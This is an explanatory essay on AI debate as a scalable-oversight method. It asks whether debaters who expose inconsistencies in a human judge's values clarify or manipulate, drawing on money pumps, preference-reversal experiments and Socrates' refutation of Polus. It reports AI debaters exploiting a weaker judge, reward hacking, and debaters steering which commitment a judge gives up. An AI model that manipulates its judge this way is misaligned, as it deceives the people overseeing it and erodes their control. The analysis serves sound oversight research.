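# Exposing inconsistencies in a human judge's values during AI debate: clarification or manipulation

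## AI debate, the human judge and reflective equilibrium

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer by themselves. Two AI systems argue over the answer, and a human reads the argument and decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. It is one of several techniques for what researchers call scalable oversight, in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

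In a debate about facts, a debater wins by showing the human judge something they did not know. When the question is what the judge wants or ought to do, a debater can also point out that two of the judge's stated values conflict. This may help the judge work out what they care about. It may also steer them, because resolving the conflict requires revising at least one of those values, and a skilful debater can influence which one the judge revises.

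The *judge* is the human who reads a debate and decides which side wins. The *principal* is the person whose wishes the AI should serve. They are often the same person, as when someone asks an assistant for advice and judges the resulting debate. A *debater* is an AI system that earns reward by persuading the judge, though people have filled this role in some experiments. A *commitment* is anything the judge has stated and stands by, whether a general principle, a verdict on a particular case or a preference between two options.

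### The debate game

In its simplest form the game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer (they may give the same one).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge can simply be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". Unlike in school debating or the courtroom, no debater is assigned a false answer to defend. After training, users can also skip the argument and take the opening answer, on the theory that a well-trained debater opens with the answer it can probably defend.

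Irving and colleagues arrived at this design by asking what happens as tasks get harder to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person cannot perform other tasks but can recognise when they are done well; the paper's example is a simulated robot doing a backflip. In still harder tasks, the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because the flaw is too subtle or the explanation too technical. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, so someone also has to look for flaws in the criticism, and then in the criticism of that criticism. A debate continues this process until it reaches a point that the person can check.

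"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Of the two debaters, Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. By design, most of what could be said about the two places never comes up. The full case for Bali is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each will have steered towards the branch where the other is weakest, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree.

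Complexity theory offers some support for the hope that short debates can settle large questions. In the theoretical model, the judge is a fast algorithm H that takes a question q and returns yes or no. On its own, H(q) can settle only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve quickly. If one AI system proposes a solution x and the judge checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. If an opponent may answer with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and the first player wins if it has a statement that survives every reply. As the number of alternating moves grows with the size of the question, debate can settle problems up to the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The result assumes debaters that play perfectly and a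 judge who makes no errors, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy.

With real judges, debate depends on a claim that "AI Safety via Debate" identifies as central, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honest answers should win, and training should produce honest debaters. The paper treats the claim as something to test and reports a small first experiment in which a machine judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The liar could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, and it still won on about one image in nine.

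Human judges have since read debates between far more capable systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, one true and one false, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above chance. The starting figure was low partly because the experiment aimed for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

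Researchers have also moved from proposing debate to training AI systems with it. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task well. They also report that debaters trained by Wells and colleagues (2026) against a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

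### Alignment as the answer a person would give on reflection

What would a correct verdict be when the question is about values? In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) start from the ordinary approach of asking people many questions about what is better or worse and training a system on the replies. The replies are often poor because people answer quickly, have biases they would disown, or lack the medical or legal knowledge a case requires. Some questions also take more thinking than anyone has time for.

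Irving and Askell nevertheless hold that a right answer exists in such cases. It is the answer the person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, as much time to think as they liked, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases. Irving and Askell call this condition reflective equilibrium and offer debate as a practical way to approximate it. In their view, an AI system is aligned if it acts on the answer the person would give in that condition.

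Because the method aims for an answer that the judge does not yet give, a debater who talks the judge out of an opinion may be doing what the method requires.

Reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy that John Rawls made famous, is the state in which a person's principles and their judgments about cases fit together after the person has adjusted each to the other. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who considers the principle that lying is always wrong but also judges that it would not be wrong to lie to save a life. They can reach equilibrium by amending the principle or by giving up the judgment.

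Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" to mean a fit among a person's views, while Irving and Askell use it in a slightly different sense, to describe the removal of a person's limitations. Irving combined the two senses in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, where he described the end point as what a human would conclude after very long and careful thought, a conclusion more or less "free of inconsistencies". On that view, finding an inconsistency in the judge's values looks like progress, but philosophers disagree about whether removing one conflict after another leads to a single end point.

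Irving and Askell write that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans, and they do not expect people's values to form a philosophically consistent whole. They draw on the economist Robert Sugden, who denied that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychology. If there is no such inner agent, removing errors may not uncover a settled set of preferences. They reply that debate does not need one, because a conversation that tries to convince somebody makes sense even if that person relies on intuition and emotion. This defends the procedure but leaves open what the judge's final verdict would be about. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on the judge, since Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the strengths of good judges and the weaknesses of bad ones.

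Irving was more cautious still in the interview, saying he did not know that he would trust reflective equilibrium "applied incautiously" and would reject it if it recommended locking in present values for good. He wanted debaters to be able to win by arguing that a question is too uncertain or too dangerous to decide yet. He acknowledged that this assumes the decision can wait.

### Questions without an answer key

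Carro and colleagues could score their human judges because one of the two statements was true. Someone who runs a debate about values has no known answer to score against. Irving and Askell point out that debate is most useful where there is no other source of truth, which is also where nobody can measure whether it worked. They suggest using cases in which part of the answer is known. For example, two résumés might be identical except that one has a name that sounds white and the other a name that sounds Black. Whatever the right hiring decision is, it should be the same for both, so a debater who wins by exploiting the name has exposed a failure. This test works for a bias that nearly everyone condemns, but it doesn't help when the judge sincerely holds two values that conflict.

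Experiments on open moral questions therefore measure something other than accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. After recording which side each of four AI models favoured, they described to the model a judge whose character conflicted with that preference and asked which side it would like to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. This suggests that a debater who knows something about the judge's values will use that knowledge. It is little evidence of how a human with those values would respond, because the judge was itself an AI model, instructed to stay neutral and not to act out the description.

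The deeper reason there is no answer key is that the judge's commitments are themselves the evidence. How long a passport office takes doesn't depend on what the judge believes, but how much warmth should count in choosing the judge's holiday depends on what the judge cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* says that even the most elegant principle has no effect on the equilibrium unless the person deliberating finds it convincing. In Knight's contrast with science, a moral thinker may drop a confident judgment because it clashes with a principle that otherwise seems compelling, but it would be quite improper for a scientist to drop a confident finding because it clashed with a pet hypothesis. So a debater who persuades the judge to throw out good evidence in a factual dispute has misled them, whereas in a dispute about values, throwing out some of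 the evidence can be a legitimate step.

The mathematics of debate does not solve this. The PSPACE theorem assumes a problem that already has a right answer, and a judge chosen for being able to find it. For a person's values, no separately defined problem exists for the judge to match.

Debaters appeal to the judge's commitments even in the simplest examples. In Irving and Askell's version of the holiday debate, one side objects that Bali is too hot and the other answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. In a 2018 talk at a London conference, Askell imagined a judge who is told that one of their decisions was biased and reminded that they don't like to be biased. The judge agrees and corrects the decision. Both appeals seem harmless, largely because the judge has no competing commitment that they want to keep; in Askell's example, the judge is not attached to the bias.

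Suppose a widower asks an AI system how to divide his estate between his son and daughter, and judges the debate himself. The first debater says, "Divide it equally, since you told us that parents should treat their children alike." The second answers, "You also told us that help should go to those who need it most, and your daughter earns a third of what your son earns." The first replies, "You said that about charity. Within your family, you should follow the principle of equal treatment." The second responds, "Treating your children alike means caring about them equally, and a parent who does that gives more to the child who has less."

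The widower did say both things, and he may never have noticed that they support different conclusions. If the third statement seems better to him, his children get equal shares, and if the fourth does, his daughter gets more. Either way, his commitments end up consistent, and he may well feel that the debate has clarified his thinking. The fact that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't protect him here, because nobody has lied. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the same worry about evidence in general, that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person interprets it.

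In training, a human judge's verdict affects how the debaters behave in later debates as well as the outcome of the current one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) describes a process in which a human judges the debate, the two systems are rewarded accordingly, and they acquire whatever traits the set-up encourages. A debater will learn to do more of whatever wins, whether that is showing judges what they care about or working out which of two values they can more easily be talked out of. The record of wins and losses may look the same in both cases, so it may not show whether pointing out an inconsistency reveals what the judge wants or lets the better debater choose what the judge will want.

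## Checking that the judge's values really conflict

A debater who says that two of the judge's values conflict may be mistaken, or may be relying on a premise that the judge never accepted. Somebody has to check the claim before the judge gives up either value. This is hard because people rarely state their values precisely enough for a contradiction to follow.

The claim to check is that the judge's commitments form an *inconsistent set*, meaning that nobody can consistently hold all of them, but dropping any one would make the rest consistent. A *repair* is giving up or amending one commitment to restore consistency. If the judge drops a commitment and the others still conflict, that commitment was not part of the problem, and the debater has given the judge no reason to abandon it.

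### Principles, cases and circles

Some principles contradict each other whatever the facts are. For example, nobody can leave all their money to their children and also leave a tenth of it to charity. But most principles conflict only under further assumptions. The widower in the estate debate had said that parents should treat their children alike and that help should go to those who need it most. A father whose children are equally well off can follow both. To get a contradiction, the debater has to add three statements that the widower hadn't made: that the daughter needs more than the son, that an inheritance counts as help, and that treating children alike means giving them equal sums. If the widower doesn't think of an inheritance as help, he can keep both principles. He can find the debater's assumptions by asking what else must be true for the two principles to conflict.

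A principle can also clash with a verdict on a single case, as in Knight's example of lying to save a life. To show such a clash, the debater needs only a principle without exceptions and a case that falls under it. The debater could be wrong about either, since the principle may have exceptions or the case may not fall under it.

Cyclic preferences are stranger, because no two of them conflict. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

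She could hold any two of these preferences without conflict. All three conflict only if she also accepts the general rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Decision theorists call this axiom *transitivity*. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) describes the view behind it, that no preference is irrational on its own but some preferences are irrational to hold together. The academic never said that she accepted transitivity, so a debater who accuses her of inconsistency should give her a reason to accept it.

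### The money pump

The best-known reason is that people with circular preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose the academic starts with contract A and will pay $1 each time she can swap her contract for one she prefers.

| Trade | Contract she then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $0 |
| A for C | C | $1 |
| C for B | B | $2 |
| B for A | A | $3 |

She preferred what she got in each trade, but she now has her original contract and $3 less. In Gustafsson's story, the dean charges $20 a trade, and after taking $60 he offers contract C again.

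For Gustafsson, a money-pump argument succeeds only if it describes a possible situation in which otherwise rational people who break the rule would spend money to end up with something that was already theirs at no cost. These people must also know from the start which choices they are going to face. The last condition rules out ordinary trickery, since someone who loses money to a better-informed opponent need not be irrational.

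A debater can easily violate the same condition. It can ask a series of harmless-looking questions and reveal where they were leading only after the judge has answered, as in the *elenchus*, Socrates' method of refuting people from premises they have granted. The judge may well contradict themselves. But a judge who had seen all the questions at the start might have qualified the first answer, so the debater should have to show the judge the full set of answers and ask whether they still accept each one.

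The simple pump also fails if the academic knows in advance that all three offers are coming, because she can reason backwards from the last one. If she had accepted the first two, she would hold B and would pay another dollar to get A. Accepting the second trade therefore means ending up with A and losing $3, while refusing it means keeping C at a cost of $1. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse the second trade. She therefore accepts only the first, paying one dollar for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

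Gustafsson's reply is to rearrange the offers. In the version he calls the Upfront Money Pump, the academic again starts with A, and the dean begins by offering to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A. If she refuses that as well, he will offer her C in exchange for A. She reasons backwards as before:

1. At the last offer she would take C, which she prefers to A.
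2. So at the second offer she is really choosing between B and C, and she would take B.
3. So at the first offer she is really choosing between B and keeping A at a cost of $1. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, and she pays.

She could have kept A for nothing by refusing three times. This time looking ahead is what makes her pay.

The rearranged pump also avoids a subtler problem. People who reason backwards normally have to trust their own later choices, even at points they could reach only by first choosing irrationally. In the Upfront Money Pump, reasoning backwards leads the academic to take the first offer, after which there are no more choices. Gustafsson therefore only has to assume that people stay rational, and trust themselves to stay rational, at points they can reach without choosing irrationally.

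Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on any dean ever doing this, because he assumes that being rational cannot be a matter of luck. On that assumption, preferences that force a person to behave irrationally in some possible situation are faulty in every situation.

The academic might instead decide at the start to keep A and refuse every offer, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this could work and rejects them all. If she still prefers C to A when the last offer comes, she acts against her own preference by refusing it. If making the plan changed her preference, she no longer has circular preferences, and the argument against them still holds.

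The explanation that she cares about sticking to plans for its own sake is harder to dismiss. Gustafsson calls this concern irrational because any reasons she had for making the plan no longer apply by the last offer. He acknowledges that this view restricts what a rational person may care about, which goes beyond a purely formal theory. Someone who values keeping their resolutions can reasonably reject that restriction, and a judge in a debate about their own values should be free to say so.

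### What a successful pump proves

If the pump works, at least one of the academic's three preferences has to change. The argument gives no hint which. Gustafsson says that its target is "the structure of your preferences", and any of three changes would mend that structure:

- If she reverses her preference for A over B, the order becomes B, C, A.
- If she reverses her preference for B over C, the order becomes C, A, B.
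- If she reverses her preference for C over A, the order becomes A, B, C.

Each repair puts a different contract first. A debater who wants her to take the assistant professorship (C) will try to make her doubt that she prefers B to C. A debater who wants her to take the full professorship (A) will tell her that she overrates the extra $1,000. Both can use the same money pump to show her, correctly, that she is inconsistent. Calling two of the contracts equally good doesn't remove the inconsistency. For example, if she calls A and B equally good but still prefers B to C and C to A, those two preferences imply that B is better than A.

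Some philosophers doubt that people must always revise circular preferences. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, makes a narrower point against a related argument. He says that a person's preferences between pairs do not settle what they would choose from all three options at once. The academic's preferences may be circular when the dean offers her contracts two at a time, yet she may still know which she wants when all three are available. If the real decision is among all three, she may be able to make it without revising anything, though her preferences between pairs would still be circular.

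### Running the pump on a student

Psychologists tried the money pump on real people in the 1960s. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with roughly equal expected value. One bet in each pair gave a high chance of a small win and the other a lower chance of a large one. Many students chose the safer bet. When they were later asked to set a selling price for each bet separately, the same students often put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

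In the third experiment, 14 male undergraduates played the bets for money. Eleven showed the same pattern, and the experimenter then interviewed them and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the experimenter explained a money pump, and two refused to change anything.

The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview was apparently one of those two. Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* dates the interview to May 1968. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. He had chosen B over A all three times, but had priced A at 550 points and B at only 400.

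Lichtenstein took him through the consequences. He would pay her 550 points for bet A, since he valued it at that. He would swap A for B, since he preferred B. He would then sell her B for 401 points, one more than his price. That left him with neither bet and 149 points poorer, and she could start again. The student laughed, agreed that his pattern of answers "ain't so good" and said he might change something.

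He then considered the two ways to remove the inconsistency and disliked both. He could lower his price for A to 399, but he said he would do that only to look rational, because he would not really sell the bet for that amount. He could choose A instead of B, but he would not be happier playing A. In the end he changed nothing, and Lichtenstein told him she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

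He had understood the argument and looked at the alternatives, and each one misdescribed what he wanted. A format that requires every judge to end the debate with consistent values would have made him say something false about himself. Lichtenstein was also not neutral between the repairs, since she had suggested before introducing the pump that he might be willing to lower the 550. Lichtenstein and Slovic say that the interviewer's comments became "more and more directive" with students who held out, so it is hard to tell how many of the nine who changed had seen an error and how many had given in.

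Lichtenstein and Slovic did not call the students irrational. Drawing on the psychologist Amos Tversky, they suggested that rough methods of pricing a bet might save effort and usually do little harm, because the world, unlike their experiment, is not designed to exploit them. This defence is weaker for a debate judge, because the debaters have a reason to look for such weaknesses.

The students may not have had circular preferences. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, explains that the pattern could come from circular preferences or from people evaluating the same bet differently depending on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured the second explanation. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, while someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. One student told them that his view of the riskier bet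 changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". Lack of effort didn't explain the inconsistency either. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding, but Braga reports that 56% of choices of the safer bet were inconsistent with the prices when students received a fixed fee, and 70% when they played for money.

A debater can make a judge's values seem to conflict by asking her to put a price on one option and later to choose between two. For example, it might ask how much she would pay for a year of home care for her mother, and later ask whether she would rather fund the care or her son's degree. If her answers conflict, she should ask herself whether they would still conflict if both questions had asked her to choose.

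### Conflicts that come from wording or timing

A hospital manager says that patients should always decide about their own treatment, but she also approves of sedating a delirious man who is pulling out his drip. A debater can take "always" literally, claim that her views conflict, and propose that doctors should instead overrule patients whenever doing so would benefit them. That gives up far more of her principle than the case requires. She was thinking of patients who are able to decide, and would have said "usually" if asked. She should ask herself whether she meant the principle to have no exceptions and, if not, find the smallest exception that covers this case.

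People can abuse this defence by adding "usually" to any principle that becomes inconvenient. The manager can test her exception on a case where it gives a less welcome result. If delirium makes a patient unable to refuse treatment, it presumably also makes him unable to consent to it. If she accepts his consent but ignores his refusal, her exception was not about his ability to decide, and the debater has found a real conflict.

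Words can also change meaning between statements. In the estate debate, the second debater removed a conflict by switching the meaning of "alike" from equal shares to equal concern, but such a switch can instead create an apparent conflict. Suppose the widower says he has always treated his children alike, though he once paid for his daughter's training as a nurse and spent nothing comparable on his son, who didn't need it. A debater who takes "alike" to mean "with equal sums" can tell him that he broke his own rule and now owes his son the difference. The widower should ask the debater to restate both claims without the word "alike". The restated claims, "I have cared about them equally" and "I have spent more on my daughter", are both true and don't conflict.

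A change of mind can also look like a conflict between values. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant in March that he would rather rent a home than buy one, then says the opposite in September after two rent increases. A debater with access to both conversations can quote them accurately side by side. Gustafsson's money pumps hold a person's preferences constant throughout, so they don't show that someone who has changed his mind is inconsistent. To check for a real conflict, the man only needs to ask himself whether he holds both preferences today. The same question matters within a single debate, because a debater might get one answer, change the judge's mind with a vivid story and then present the earlier answer as evidence of confusion.

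Lichtenstein and Slovic took precautions against carelessness in their third experiment. Each student answered every question three times. Before the final answer, which was binding, the experimenter reminded him of his first two and invited him to reconsider. In 32% of comparisons the student still chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher, while the opposite mismatch occurred in 5%. Under the error model that best fit their data, carelessness alone would have produced the two mismatches equally often.

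Repeating a question can change the answer, so it is an imperfect check. Braga reports an experiment by Harold Lindman in which the prices people gave had become more consistent with their choices by the sixth round. An auditor who keeps only the last round of answers would miss that change.

### Options that differ in something the judge cares about

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks turning it down would be cowardly.

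These preferences form a circle when the options are described by place names, and a debater can use them to talk Maurice into a trip he dreads: "You prefer mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. So you should prefer mountaineering to Rome." The argument fails because "staying at home" covers two different options. Staying at home is comfortable in both comparisons, but it is also cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Once Maurice separates the two options, he has a ranking with no circle: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, then home with cowardice. He could have answered the debater by asking, "Is staying at home the same option in both comparisons?"

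But this remedy can remove any cycle of preferences. Filipović imagines an investor named Herb who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he happens to feel about each pair. He too could claim that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are separate options. If that were always enough, nobody could ever violate transitivity. A debater defending a judge's values could use the same remedy to hide a real inconsistency in them.

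Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice is such a difference, but Herb's moods are not. Filipović objects that this test for difference soon becomes unclear. Suppose Maurice's reason had been that he would feel silly spending the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, having just refused to visit some. To decide whether feeling silly counts, we must already know what it is rational for Maurice to care about, which is what the test was supposed to determine. Filipović suggests giving up the idea that everyone's preferences must be transitive in every domain.

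In a debate about a judge's values, someone has to decide which differences between options count. If the judge may count any difference, no debater can ever show that the judge's preferences are circular. But if someone else decides, that person has begun to decide what the judge may value.

Gustafsson proposes a test that avoids much of the difficulty because it accepts Maurice's own explanation. Maurice says he prefers the mountains to home because staying home would be cowardly, so the debater should ask him about a case where it wouldn't be. Suppose he went climbing last weekend, and nobody, himself included, could call it cowardly to stay in today. Would he still rather go mountaineering than stay at home? If not, he never had circular preferences. If so, he prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains and the mountains to home, cowardice no longer explains his preference for the mountains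 over home, and the dean's pump works on him.

### Options the judge cannot rank

*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) considers someone comparing a career in law with a career as a clarinettist. This person may not want to rank either career above the other or call them equally good. A small change to one option shows whether the person considers them equal. If so, an extra $500 a year for the lawyer would make the person prefer law. If it doesn't, the person has no ranking of the two, which Gustafsson calls a preferential gap.

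A debater who treats "I can't say" as "they are equal" can derive a contradiction from it. On that reading, the law career with the extra $500 is as good as the clarinet career, which is as good as the law career without it, so the $500 makes no difference. But the person would rather have the $500. A debater can also demand an answer ("If you had to pick, which would it be?") and record a series of arbitrary picks as preferences, which may easily be circular. The judge can detect both tactics by asking, "Would a small improvement to one of these settle it for me?"

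The gap is not necessarily an inconsistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require people to rank everything. Most decision theorists require only that a person *could* fill in the missing rankings without breaking other rules such as transitivity, and the would-be clarinettist can do that.

Gustafsson disagrees and offers a money pump against gaps too. Suppose the person cannot rank the clarinet career against the law job, with or without the extra $500. They start in the law job with the extra $500, swap that job for the clarinet career, and then swap the clarinet career for the law job without the $500. They end up with the same job for $500 a year less, although neither swap went against a preference.

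*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts a simple defence by Thornley (2023), which is to refuse any offer that is worse than something you have already turned down. The person remembers giving up the better-paid law job and refuses the worse-paid one. Petersen (2023) developed this into a formal rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

In Gustafsson's longer series of offers, someone who guards against bad later choices pays a small fee at the start. But that argument assumes that options a person can no longer have should not affect what they choose now, and Thornley's defence rejects this assumption. People who remember what they gave up and decline to go below it don't seem confused, and they lose nothing by doing so, so the money pump against gaps is much less persuasive than the one against circular preferences. A judge with a gap therefore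 has nothing to repair, but does need to be able to answer "I can't rank these", because a format that accepts only a choice between two options will record a preference the judge does not have.

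## Deciding which commitment to give up

Even when a debater's claim of conflict has passed every check, it doesn't establish which commitment the judge should drop or amend. The academic was in the same position after the money pump. Plato's dialogues contain a much older case, in which a man conceded although he could have resolved the conflict in several other ways.

### How Socrates refuted Polus

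In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues with Polus, a man trained in rhetoric who thinks that wrongdoers can be happy. Polus's example is Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother. Socrates holds that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus answers that nobody believes that. Socrates offers to show that Polus himself believes it, with only one witness, "the man himself with whom I find myself arguing".

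This is the elenchus, and it goes as follows:

1. Polus says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it.
2. He grants that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
3. He agrees that fine things, such as beautiful bodies, music and good laws, are fine because they are pleasant or beneficial. Shameful things must then be shameful because they are painful or bad.
4. So if one thing is more shameful than another, it must be more painful, or worse, or both.
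5. He grants that people who do wrong are not in more pain than their victims.
6. Doing wrong must therefore be worse than suffering it, which contradicts what he said at the start.

Polus concedes, "by this argument at least". A little later, Socrates asks whether he has proved his view true, and Polus says that he apparently has.

Polus did not have to give up his opening claim. He could have rejected step 3 and returned to his first answer to Socrates, that "shameful" and "bad" do not mean the same. He could also have questioned the comparison of pain in step 5. *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005) recounts an objection by the classicist Gregory Vlastos, who asked to whom the shameful thing is supposed to be painful. In Socrates' own example, a beautiful body delights the person looking at it. By the same standard, a shameful act would pain the people who see it, and they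 may find the wrongdoer's conduct more painful to witness than the victim's suffering. Socrates compares only the wrongdoer's pain with the victim's. According to the paper, there is a good reply to Vlastos, but Polus never raised the objection.

Callicles, who has been listening, resolves the inconsistency differently. He says that Polus should never have granted that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and did so only because he was ashamed to say what he thought. Callicles also accuses Socrates of exploiting two meanings of "shameful". Doing wrong is more shameful by convention, but by nature whatever is worse is more shameful, and Callicles thinks that suffering wrong is worse. On his account, Polus spoke of convention and Socrates drew a conclusion about nature. *Callicles' Great Speech in the Gorgias* argues that Plato gives Callicles plausible reasons for this charge, without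 deciding whether it is correct.

Callicles and Socrates can both accept that Polus contradicted himself, but they disagree about which of his statements was the mistake. Socrates comes close to acknowledging that there is a choice about which to give up. When Polus calls it extraordinary to conclude, later on, that wrongdoers should use rhetoric to denounce themselves, Socrates replies that they must either overturn what they agreed earlier or accept that the conclusion follows.

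The remark about shame applies to AI debate. A judge whose answers go on record may endorse a principle because denying it would look bad. If a debater then shows that the principle contradicts something she believes, she may give up the belief rather than take back a principle she never really held.

### The problem of the elenchus

Vlastos asked in 1983 how Socrates could claim to have proved anyone's thesis false. *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of the scholarship that followed, sets out the pattern in question. Someone asserts a thesis *p*. Socrates gets them to agree to premises *Q*, and both see that *Q* implies not-*p*. Socrates then announces that *p* is false. But he has given no reason for believing *Q*, so he has shown only that *p* and *Q* cannot all be true. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus".

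His solution was that Socrates relied on two further assumptions:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

Together they imply (C), that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one were false, then by (A) he would also hold true beliefs that contradicted it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent. Since Socrates believes the premises in *Q*, they are true, and *p* must be false. If Polus tried to save *p* by withdrawing a premise, Socrates could find other beliefs Polus holds that contradict *p*. Vlastos thought that Socrates' evidence for both assumptions was that his own beliefs had survived every argument so far, and that other people's false beliefs had always turned out to conflict with something else they believed.

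This defence does not extend to a pair of AI debaters. They argue for opposite answers, so they cannot both be arguing from true moral beliefs, and a record of winning would show only that a debater persuades judges. Even if (A) is true of the judge, so that her true beliefs contradict each of her false ones, she still has to work out which beliefs are true.

The philosopher Richard Kraut replied to Vlastos in the same year. He thought it would be astonishing for Socrates to assume that he could always find another argument, however often someone withdrew a premise, because Socrates had only a finite number of arguments. He also denied that Socrates thought his own beliefs were consistent, since Socrates often said he was perplexed and Kraut took him at his word. More importantly, Kraut thought there was no problem to solve, because every proof starts from premises it does not prove, and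 a proof is good if those premises are obviously true.

Kraut's last point explains why exposing a conflict often settles the matter. In the résumé example, a judge who learns that the name swayed her will drop her decision, because she is much surer that names should not matter. But this works only when one commitment is clearly more credible than the other. Vlastos conceded in reply that, outside the *Gorgias*, there is no evidence that Socrates assumed (A). According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, he now thought that Socrates simply chose premises so reasonable, and so "well-entrenched" in the other person's beliefs, that he saw no serious risk of that person going back on them. Vlastos adds that the people Socrates questions never do, but Callicles does so on Polus's behalf within a few pages.

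Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, denies that the premises have any such advantage. In Benson's view, Socrates requires only that the other person believe the premises, and he requires the same of the thesis. Socrates can therefore conclude only that the thesis and the premises are not all true, and that the person lacks the knowledge they claimed. Benson counts 21 characters whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant. Others amend their answer, offer a new one or walk off.

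The survey also describes an argument for favouring the premises by a scholar named Santana, who holds that they have more evidence behind them because Socrates and the other person both accept them, while only the other person accepts the thesis. This argument has some force if Socrates is sincere, but very little in an AI debate, where a debater gains by endorsing whichever of the judge's commitments helps its side.

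A judge who makes her views consistent by giving up the wrong commitment may not be better off. The philosopher Donald Davidson explains why in *Plato's Philosopher*. Everyone holds some false beliefs without knowing which ones they are, so making their beliefs consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge". If Polus was right about suffering wrong and mistaken about shame, he left the conversation with one more error than he started with.

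### Losing by small steps

Conflicts are harder to judge when the proof is long. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus complains that people cannot answer Socrates but are not convinced either. They think that because they lack skill in asking and answering questions, they go slightly wrong at each step, until the small errors add up and seem to overturn all their earlier opinions. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom a stronger opponent hems in until they have no move left.

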